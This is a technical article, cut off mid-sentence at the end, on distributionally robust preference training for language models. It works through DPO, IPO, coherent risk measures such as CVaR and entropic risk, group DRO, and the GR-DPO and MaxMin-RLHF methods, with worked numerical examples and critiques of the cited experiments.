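# Adversarial and distributionally robust preference learning over groups of prompts

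## Preference training and the adversary behind a risk measure

Distributionally robust preference learning is a group of methods for training language models on human preferences. Developers commonly show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model to make responses like the preferred one more likely. This training minimises the average loss over all the comparisons. The average can be low even if the model answers some kinds of prompt badly, or serves some kinds of people badly, as long as they make up a small part of the data. The robust methods minimise a worst-case loss instead. Training becomes a game in which an adversary chooses, within set limits, how to weight or alter the comparisons, and the model has to perform well under that choice.

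Many of the limits on the adversary come from mathematical finance, where banks and regulators wanted a single number for the risk of a financial position. Because a mean hides rare large losses, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a better measure should have. Any risk measure with these properties equals the worst expected loss that an adversary could produce by reweighting the possible outcomes. The same theorem, applied to groups of prompts instead of market scenarios, connects training methods that use a risk measure to those that reweight groups.

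### Preference pairs and the losses built on them

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a labeller preferred and a response $y_l$ that the labeller rejected. The policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already tuned on good example answers.

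Most methods need a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The probability that the response with the higher reward is preferred depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when the gap is 1, and about 0.95 when the gap is 3. The model cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

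Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using such data, first estimates the reward function from the pairs. It then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward function is only an estimate, and a policy trained without it will learn to produce responses that score well only because the estimate is wrong.

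For each prompt, the policy that solves this problem is the reference policy tilted towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs this formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives a sum of two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under $\pi^*$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the other is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, which Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, write as

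$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad h_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $h_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference. At the start of training, $h_\pi=0$ and every pair has loss $\log 2\approx 0.693$. If the policy doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then $h_\pi=\log 4\approx 1.39$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626.

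This logistic loss never stops falling as $h_\pi$ grows. When every labeller prefers the same response, the DPO loss therefore has no finite minimiser. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues (2024), uses a squared loss on preference probabilities instead. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give it in a general form, here for a single prompt:

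$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\rho}\Big[\Big(h_\pi(y,y')-\frac{\bar P(y)-\bar P(y')}{\beta}\Big)^{2}\Big],\qquad \bar P(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y''\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'')\big].$$

Training draws pairs of responses from $\rho$ and compares each response with opposing responses from $\mu$. The average $\bar P(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against those opposing responses, and $h_\pi(y,y')$ is DPO's $h_\pi$ with $y$ in the place of the preferred response and $y'$ in the place of the rejected one. The target for $h_\pi$ is the difference between the two responses' win rates, divided by $\beta$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target's absolute value is at most $1/\beta$, which is 10 at $\beta=0.1$. The loss doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so $P$ can be any table of preference probabilities, including one with circular preferences.

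### What an average conceals

Both losses average over the training pairs. Suppose that 80% of the pairs for some prompt come from people who prefer response A, 20% come from people who prefer B, and the policy cannot distinguish the two groups. DPO then settles where $\sigma(\beta h_\pi)=0.8$, with $h_\pi$ measured in favour of A. Training lowers the average loss from 0.693 to about 0.50 and the majority's loss to 0.22, but it raises the minority's loss to 1.61, more than twice its initial value. A plot of the average loss does not show this increase.

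Ramesh and colleagues start with the same case of a majority and a minority that disagree, but they also mention causes that don't require disagreement. A group may have contributed few preference pairs, or its preferences may be harder to learn. These causes remain even when the prompt includes a group label that lets the policy answer each group differently. A prompt group is any set of prompts, with their preference data, that share a label such as a topic, a level of difficulty, or the severity of the harm a bad answer could do. It doesn't have to represent a group of people.

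Win rates hide differences in the same way. Suppose half the labellers prefer a response to its rivals 90% of the time and the other half prefer it only 30% of the time. Its mean win rate is 0.6, the same as that of a response that every labeller prefers 60% of the time. A method that optimises the expected win rate cannot distinguish between the two responses, and Horwitz and colleagues build their case on this point.

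### Ambiguity sets, CVaR and entropic risk

The running example has four prompt groups. They make up shares $p=(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ of the data, and the current policy has average losses $L=(0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,1.2)$ on them. The mean loss is 0.44, and the worst group's loss is 1.2, nearly three times the mean.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest expected loss over a whole set of distributions. In the notation of Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the problem is

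$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(\widehat P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;\xi)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\xi$ for one observation and $\widehat P$ for the distribution of the training data. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}(\widehat P)$ contains the distributions from which the adversary may choose, and its radius fixes how far it reaches from $\widehat P$. In the four-group case a distribution is just a list of weights $q=(q_1,\dots,q_4)$, and the expected loss is $\sum_g q_gL_g$.

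A risk measure summarises the distribution of losses in one number, giving bad outcomes more weight than the mean does. The simplest candidate is a quantile, which the finance literature calls value at risk. For the worst quarter of the data in the example it is 0.6, because losses above 0.6 make up only a tenth of the data. It would still be 0.6 if the loss of the worst group were 12 instead of 1.2. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, object to value at risk because it ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile and can penalise diversification.

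Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ repairs the defect by averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha=0.25$ the worst quarter contains the whole fourth group, which has share 0.1, and another 0.15 from the third group:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}(L)=\frac{0.1\times 1.2+0.15\times 0.6}{0.25}=0.84.$$

At $\alpha=1$ CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the maximum.

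Entropic risk makes no cut-off. It weights every outcome exponentially by how bad it is, with a strength $\tau>0$:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\tau(L)=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_g p_g\,e^{\tau L_g}.$$

The entropic risk is close to the mean for small $\tau$ and close to the maximum for large $\tau$. In the example at $\tau=2$, the sum is $0.597+0.668+0.664+1.102=3.031$, so the entropic risk is $\tfrac12\log 3.031\approx 0.554$.

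### Why a coherent risk measure is a worst case

*Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) states the conditions for coherence in terms of losses. A constant loss $c$ has risk $c$. The risk of a weighted average of two loss vectors is at most the same weighted average of their risks (convexity). Raising losses never lowers the risk (monotonicity). Multiplying all losses by a positive factor multiplies the risk by that factor (positive homogeneity). A further technical condition on limits holds automatically when there are finitely many groups and the risk is always finite.

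One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove. If $R(L)$ is the largest expected loss over any fixed set of weightings, then $R$ meets all the conditions, because each expected loss meets them and taking the largest preserves them.

For the other half, start with a coherent $R$ and some loss vector $L^0$. Since $R$ is convex, it has a supporting plane at $L^0$: there are numbers $w_g$ such that, for every $L$,

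$$R(L)\ \ge\ R(L^0)+\sum_g w_g\,(L_g-L^0_g).$$

When $L=tL^0$, homogeneity turns the inequality into $(t-1)\big(R(L^0)-\sum_g w_gL^0_g\big)\ge 0$. This holds for $t$ both above and below 1, so the second factor is zero and $R(L^0)=\sum_g w_gL^0_g$. The supporting-plane inequality then reduces to $R(L)\ge\sum_g w_gL_g$ for every $L$.

It remains to show that the $w_g$ are probabilities. A loss of 1 in every group has risk 1, so $\sum_g w_g\le 1$. A loss of $-1$ in every group has risk $-1$, so $\sum_g w_g\ge 1$. A loss of $-1$ in one group and 0 elsewhere has risk at most 0, by monotonicity, so $-w_g\le 0$. The weights are therefore non-negative and sum to one. Repeating the argument at every $L^0$ yields a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of weightings with

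$$R(L)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \sum_g q_gL_g.$$

Rockafellar's theorem, which covers random losses in general, gives a one-to-one correspondence between coherent risk measures and closed, convex sets of reweightings. A developer who picks a coherent risk measure therefore also picks an ambiguity set, even without writing it down.

Without positive homogeneity the adversary faces a price in place of a fence. Föllmer and Weber, whose account follows the textbook by Föllmer and Schied, show that a convex risk measure typically has the form

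$$R(L)=\sup_{q}\Big\{\sum_g q_gL_g-a(q)\Big\},$$

where the penalty $a(q)$ says how much a weighting costs the adversary. In the coherent case the penalty takes only the values zero and infinity, which amounts to a set.

Finance mostly uses the value of the maximum, and *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* states explicitly that it does not matter in that setting which distribution attains it. Training also depends on which distribution that is. Where the adversary's best weighting $q^*$ is unique, the gradient of the risk with respect to the model's parameters is $\sum_g q^*_g\nabla L_g(\theta)$. Each training step is therefore an ordinary weighted gradient step whose weights change with the losses.

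### The adversary's limits, measure by measure

The table shows how the adversary responds to the four groups under each rule. The radii of the KL and chi-squared balls are illustrative.

| Rule | Limit on the weights $q$ | Adversary's weights | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $q=p$ | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Total-variation ball, radius 0.1 | $\tfrac12\sum_g\lvert q_g-p_g\rvert\le 0.1$ | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.54 |
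| Entropic risk, $\tau=2$ | penalty $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ | 0.20, 0.22, 0.22, 0.36 | 0.554 |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 0.25 | $\sum_g (q_g-p_g)^2/p_g\le 0.25$ | 0.24, 0.28, 0.25, 0.23 | 0.587 |
| KL ball, radius 0.282 | $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)\le 0.282$ | 0.20, 0.22, 0.22, 0.36 | 0.695 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.25$ | $q_g\le p_g/0.25$ | 0, 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Maximum over groups | none | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.2 |

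An adversary with no limit on how it weights the groups puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the maximum loss over groups equals the maximum weighted average loss over all weightings. Ramesh and colleagues use this identity in group-robust DPO (GR-DPO), whose ambiguity set consists of every mixture of the groups' data.

CVaR caps the ratio of new weight to old at $1/\alpha$. The adversary raises the worst group's weight to its cap, moves on to the next worst, and stops when the weights sum to one. In the example, each group's cap is four times its share. The fourth group reaches its cap of 0.4, and the third gets the remaining 0.6, which is below its cap of 0.8. The boundary of the worst quarter therefore falls inside the third group. The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this by saying that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability.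 *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) shows that CVaR stays coherent on distributions with such atoms.

Attaching a multiplier $c$ to the condition that the weights sum to one turns the adversary's problem into a minimisation over a single number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_c\Big\{c+\frac1\alpha\sum_g p_g\max(0,\,L_g-c)\Big\}.$$

In the example the minimum is at $c=0.6$, where the formula gives $0.6+4\times0.1\times0.6=0.84$. The best $c$ is the value at risk, and the minimum is the conditional value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev's method in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* relies on finding both with one optimisation. A training procedure can update $c$ alongside the model without sorting the losses.

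For entropic risk the adversary may choose any weights but pays $\frac1\tau\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ for them. Let $q^*_g$ be proportional to $p_ge^{\tau L_g}$. Writing out the divergence from $q$ to $q^*$ gives the identity

$$\sum_g q_gL_g-\frac1\tau\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)=\mathrm{Ent}_\tau(L)-\frac1\tau\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert q^*).$$

The last term is never positive and is zero only at $q=q^*$, so $q^*$ is the adversary's best choice and the entropic risk is the value it achieves. With $\tau=2$, the expected loss under $q^*$ is 0.695 and the penalty is 0.141, and their difference is the 0.554 found before. The tilt has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, which multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, with $1/\tau$ restraining the adversary as $\beta$ restrains the policy.

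Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, because it does not scale in proportion to the losses. Doubling all four losses raises it from 0.554 to about 1.409, which is well over twice as much, whereas CVaR would exactly double. Scaling up the training loss therefore leaves a CVaR adversary's weights unchanged but makes an entropic adversary more aggressive, unless $\tau$ shrinks in proportion.

A KL ball replaces the divergence penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence. The worst-case weights are again an exponential tilt of the shares, with $\tau$ set so that the divergence equals the radius, unless the radius is large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on the worst group. In the example, a radius of 0.282 produces the same weights as entropic risk at $\tau=2$, but the reported value is 0.695 because no divergence penalty is subtracted. The two rules give the same gradient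 at these losses but behave differently as the losses change. When the groups' losses move closer together, the penalty keeps $\tau$ fixed and the weights move back toward the shares, while the ball keeps the divergence fixed and $\tau$ rises.

For a small enough radius $\varepsilon$, the worst expected loss over the chi-squared ball is the mean loss plus $\sqrt\varepsilon$ standard deviations. In the example, with $\varepsilon=0.25$, this is $0.44+0.5\times0.294=0.587$. The formula holds there only up to $\varepsilon=1.5$. Beyond that it would need a negative weight on the first group, which is the best served, and training could lower the objective by making that group worse. Rockafellar rejects the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation for the corresponding reason, that it is not monotonic. The chi-squared ball avoids this problem by keeping the weights non-negative.

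The adversary can move up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total weight within a total-variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and it raises the mean loss most by moving weight from the group with the lowest loss to the group with the highest. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the first group, with loss 0.2, to the fourth, with loss 1.2, raises the mean by $0.1\times(1.2-0.2)$, from 0.44 to 0.54.

These limits affect small groups very differently. If a group has 1% of the data and by far the highest loss, CVaR at 0.25 lets its weight rise to at most 4%, the chi-squared ball of radius 0.25 to about 6%, and the total-variation ball of radius 0.1 to 11%. The plain maximum gives it all the weight, however few pairs it has.

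### Losses, payoffs and tails

A risk measure on losses measures the upper tail, where the worst outcomes are. For payoffs such as win rates or rewards, the worst outcomes are in the lower tail. Since a payoff $Z$ is a loss of $-Z$, the lower-tail CVaR of $Z$ is minus the upper-tail CVaR of $-Z$, and the payoff form of entropic risk is $-\frac1\tau\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\tau Z}]$. The adversary then minimizes the expected payoff. The response that wins 90% of the time with half the labellers and 30% with the others has a lower-tail CVaR of 0.3 at $\alpha=0.5$ and a payoff-form entropic value of about 0.515 at $\tau=2$. The response that wins 60% of the time with everyone has a value of 0.6 under both.

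The literature uses different sign conventions and different meanings of $\alpha$. Föllmer and Weber apply the risk measure to payoffs and interpret its value as the capital a position needs, so adding a sure gain of $m$ lowers the risk by $m$. Rockafellar's $\alpha$ is a confidence level, so his CVaR at 0.8 averages over the worst 20% of outcomes. But his list of risk envelopes gives the cap on the density as $1/\alpha$, which is correct only if $\alpha$ is the size of the tail. Horwitz and colleagues define a convex risk measure as one that falls when outcomes rise but increases by $c$ when every outcome increases by $c$, which is impossible. Their formulas for CVaR and entropic risk in Appendix F use the payoff convention with the lower tail and are correct under that convention.

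### What the adversary may change

The equivalence holds for any kind of uncertain outcome, so a risk measure alone does not determine a training method. A developer also has to decide which part of the data or the game the adversary controls.

The adversary may control only the weights of given groups, as in GR-DPO, and leave the data inside each group unchanged. Or it may reweight individual prompts, which requires no group labels and gives it more ways to raise the loss. Suppose that the first group's loss of 0.2 is an average over 95% of its prompts at 0.1 and 5% at 2.1, and that within each of the other groups all prompts have the same loss. Under CVaR at 0.25, an adversary over groups gives the first group no weight. An adversary over prompts puts weight on those 5% first, which raises the CVaR from 0.84 to 0.96.

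The adversary's third target is the preference data, where it can change which response won or what the pairs contain. Within a KL or chi-squared ball, it can only reweight pairs in the data, because both divergences become infinite once it puts weight on any other pair. A Wasserstein ball limits how far the adversary may move data, so it can also put weight on pairs that nobody collected. The adversary may instead select among the responses that the policy samples for a prompt, so that a rare harmful answer outweighs many good ones. In a preference game, where two policies compete to produce the preferred response, the adversary may shift weight towards the opposing responses that are hardest to beat.

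When a method combines two of these adversaries, their order can matter even if one of the risk measures is a plain expectation. Horwitz and colleagues, who nest a risk measure over opposing responses with one over annotators, write that the two orders agree in that case, but a small example shows otherwise. Suppose one annotator prefers a response over opposing response A with probability 0.9 and over opposing response B with probability 0.3, and a second annotator has these probabilities swapped. Taking the worst opposing response for each annotator and then averaging over annotators gives 0.3. Averaging over annotators first and then taking the worst opposing response gives 0.6.

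## Protecting the worst named group

Developers often know in advance how the prompts in a preference dataset differ. It may record each labeller's country, the subject of each question, or whether a prompt asks for something dangerous. Group DRO uses these labels to define groups. Its adversary controls only the groups' weights, so training focuses on the group where the model performs worst.

One reason for this standard is fairness. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the standard from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which holds that a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off member. Another reason is that developers rarely know the mix of users or tasks a model will encounter. A model with a low loss in every group will have a low average loss under any mix of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust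 Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also argue that a large ball around the training distribution, of the kind described earlier, contains many implausible distributions, and that a model trained to handle all of them may be too cautious. Named groups let a developer use prior knowledge of which shifts are likely.

### From image classifiers to preference data

Group DRO is older than preference training. Sagawa and colleagues credit the setting to Hu and colleagues (2018), who studied changes in how often each label occurs, and to Oren and colleagues (2019), who studied changes in the sources of text for language models. They themselves applied it to large neural classifiers, with the objective

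$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. Their groups came from spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in most of the data but fail in part of it. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. A classifier trained on the average loss reached 94.8% accuracy on the test set but only 41.1% in its worst group.

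With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 37.8% for average-loss training with the same penalty. Its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%. The worst-group gain depended on the penalty, since without it both methods fitted the training images almost perfectly and scored 41.1% in the worst group.

A developer could also give rare groups a higher weight before training and keep it fixed. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Fixed weights correct for a group's size but not for how hard the group is to learn.

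### The GR-DPO objective

Ramesh and colleagues apply the idea to DPO. They join the group label $g$ to the prompt $x$, as an index or a phrase, and write the result as $x_g$. In their experiment on survey data, the prompt asks for the opinion of people in a named country. Two groups can then prefer opposite answers to the same question without contradicting each other, because the policy receives different prompts. The classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues could not use the group label as input, because the labels were available only during training.

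Each of the $K$ groups has its own set $\mathcal{D}_g$ of $N_g$ preference pairs, and there are $N$ pairs in total. GR-DPO minimises the largest of the groups' DPO losses:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g)\;=\;\min_\pi\ \max_{q\in\Delta}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g).$$

The simplex $\Delta$ is the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The right-hand side describes a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains what the policy loses. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy and a set of weights such that neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. At an equilibrium, every group with positive weight has the same loss and no other group has a higher one, because otherwise the adversary could gain by moving weight to a group with a higher loss.

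Proposition 1 in the preprint, which became Proposition 3.1 in the version published at NeurIPS, concerns log-linear policies. In these, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed vector of features. Training only the last layer of a language model gives a policy of this kind. If the reference policy is uniform, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot[\phi(x_g,y_w)-\phi(x_g,y_l)]\big).$$

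This loss is convex in $\theta$, and the weighted sum of such losses is linear in $q$. Ramesh and colleagues therefore conclude from Sion's minimax theorem that an equilibrium exists.

The proposition requires only that the set of permitted parameters be convex, which doesn't guarantee that a minimum exists. If some direction of $\theta$ orders every pair correctly, the logistic loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows in that direction, and no finite $\theta$ attains the minimum. The set must also be closed and bounded. When all layers of a language model are trained, the loss is not convex in the parameters, so the proposition doesn't apply.

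The worst case over groups has to be taken in the preference loss. Ramesh and colleagues show that taking it in the reward-maximisation step instead leaves the best policy unchanged, because a policy that sees the group label can solve each group's problem separately.

### One step of training

Finding the worst group exactly would require computing every group's loss at every step. Ramesh and colleagues' Algorithm 1 uses one preference pair at a time and keeps a running set of weights. Each step has four parts:

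1. Draw a group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, and draw a preference pair from it.
2. Compute the pair's loss $\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$ and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move the parameters by $-\eta_\theta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate, and project them back into the permitted set if they have left it.

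In the paper, the loss in this algorithm is written as $\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, without the minus sign. Implemented as written, it would shrink the weight of badly served groups and make preferred responses less likely. GR-DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$.

The weights are easier to follow in a simpler version that uses every group's loss at each update. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.4 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.5. The update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ and $e^{0.6}\approx1.82$, then divides them by their sum, which gives about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses did not change, the second group's weight would be 0.88 after five updates and 0.98 after ten. The weights depend on all past losses, and they keep shifting towards the worst group until its loss falls.

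The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for sampling groups in proportion to their size. A group with a fifth of the data is drawn in a fifth of the steps, but each of its updates is multiplied by five. On average, the parameters therefore follow the gradient of $\sum_g q_g\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g)$, regardless of group size. The factor also makes the updates noisier. If the second group in the example held a fifth of the data, a single draw from it with loss 1.2 would multiply its weight by $e^{3}\approx20$ and raise it from 0.5 to 0.95 after normalization.

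For a single pair, the parameter update is proportional to

$$q_g\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta h_\pi\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_g)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_g)\big].$$

Apart from $q_g$, the terms are the same as in ordinary DPO. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$ is large for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

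Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex and bounded, the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. The proof applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, but the algorithm returns the final ones. The bound contains the factor $\sqrt{N/\min_g N_g}$, so one very small group weakens the guarantee for every group. Sampling the groups equally often would replace this factor with $\sqrt K$, which is never larger. For two groups with 80% and 20% of the data, the factors are 2.24 and 1.41. Ramesh and colleagues still present sampling groups in proportion to their size as their main algorithm because it was the most numerically stable.

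Having more groups also increases the number of samples needed. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same game for general convex losses. With $m$ groups, the best known methods need on the order of $m\log m/\epsilon^2$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, so going from 5 groups to 50 multiplies the requirement by about 24. The paper's algorithm keeps this rate and lets the number of samples vary from round to round, for example with the number of expert annotators available. It assumes that the learner can choose which groups to sample, but a developer with a finished dataset can sample only from the data already collected.

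The same scheme works with IPO, which gives GR-IPO. For a labelled pair the IPO loss is $\big(h_\pi-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. With a log-linear policy and fixed weights, minimising it is a weighted regression with the exact solution

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top WS)^{-1}S^\top W\mathbf{1}.$$

Each row of $S$ is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses in one pair, and the diagonal matrix $W$ weights that pair by $q_g/N_g$. Training can then alternate between updating the adversary and solving exactly for the policy, a step that needs no learning rate.

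### Experiments on artificial and survey preferences

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial preferences, where they knew the true rewards. Two groups with mirrored preferences chose between a few discrete actions, and the training data held 300 compared pairs. The groups differed in size (20% and 80% of the data), in difficulty, or in both. They varied difficulty by having one group compare the two most distant actions and the other the two closest, which are harder to tell apart. They compared GR-DPO and GR-IPO with plain DPO and IPO and with versions that weighted each pair by the inverse of its group's size, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

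The robust methods had the lowest worst-group validation loss when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. The paper plots these results without giving exact values. Inverse-size weighting came close to the robust methods when only size differed, but it had no effect when only difficulty differed, because it gives equal weights to groups of equal size. These comparisons support the claim that adaptive weights respond to difficulty as well as to size.

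The appendix has less favourable results for GR-IPO. When Ramesh and colleagues gave both groups the same features but made them differ in difficulty, GR-IPO still had a lower worst-group validation loss than IPO, but its worst-group reward error was higher. Reward error measures the true reward lost by taking the policy's most probable action, so it is closer than validation loss to what a user would care about. They attribute the result to overfitting. GR-DPO had the lowest reward error in the same setting.

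The test on real data used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues used data from five countries: Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen other answer as the rejected one. They first trained Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google, for one epoch to give the most popular answer, then compared IPO with GR-IPO over five runs. They did not test GR-DPO, the logistic version, on this data, so the evidence for it comes only from the artificial preferences.

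With $\beta=0.01$, the IPO target $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ is 50, and every pair starts with a loss of 2,500. This large loss explains the adversary's tiny step size of $5\times10^{-7}$. At the start of training, one draw from the Chinese data raises that group's weight by about 1% before the weights are rescaled.

GR-IPO ended with lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst group than IPO, and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. The paper again shows these results only in plots. Groups 2 and 5 had the lowest accuracy after the first stage of training, and GR-IPO raised their weights during the second. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five countries, so a shortage of examples would not explain its low accuracy.

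The improvement was probably measured on few test pairs. Ramesh and colleagues kept 10% of the data for testing, which is about 57 pairs for Egypt and 71 for Japan if they held out the same share of each country's data. A single pair would then change a country's accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. They also used a higher learning rate for GR-IPO than for IPO, and lowered it based on the worst-group loss for GR-IPO and the average loss for IPO. The experiment shows that the method can work on a small language model with five groups, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be in other settings.

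### Mixing the worst case with the average

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative. A single hard group can take most of the weight and pull the policy away from everyone else. They also note that the method offers no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and similar difficulty. Their reply to the problem of conservatism is a second objective, which mixes an average with the worst case:

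$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g\;=\;\max_{q\in\Delta}\sum_g\big[(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi q_g\big]L_g .$$

Here $L_g$ is the DPO loss of group $g$, the developer fixes the weights $\mu_g$, and $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the total weight that the adversary controls. No group's weight can fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. In the running example, with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, $\mu$ equal to the data shares and $\chi=0.5$, the adversary's best choice gives total weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.55, and the objective is 0.82. CVaR at 0.25 had nearly the same value, 0.84, but gave the first two groups no weight.

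Ramesh and colleagues tried six values of $\chi$ with GR-IPO on artificial data whose groups differed in size and difficulty. As $\chi$ rose from 0 to 1, the worst group's loss fell and the average loss rose. At $\chi=0$, GR-IPO weighted groups by inverse size, so the experiment measures what the adversary adds beyond correcting for size. They leave the choice of $\chi$ for a given application to future work.

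### A separate reward model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, which came out a few months before GR-DPO, applies the worst-case objective to reinforcement learning. Chakraborty and colleagues first establish a limit on a single reward model that has no information about who is judging. Fitting such a model averages the groups' preferences. With two groups, the average differs from the preferences of group $u$ by $1-\eta(u)$ times the disagreement between the groups, where $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data. In the earlier case of an 80% majority and a 20% minority, the average is therefore four times as far from the minority's preferences as from the majority's. They derive a lower bound on the resulting error in the reward model, and from it a lower bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for that group. They call this an impossibility result, but it does not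 cover GR-DPO, whose reward depends on $x_g$ and can therefore differ between groups.

Their own method learns a reward function $r_u$ for each group and then solves

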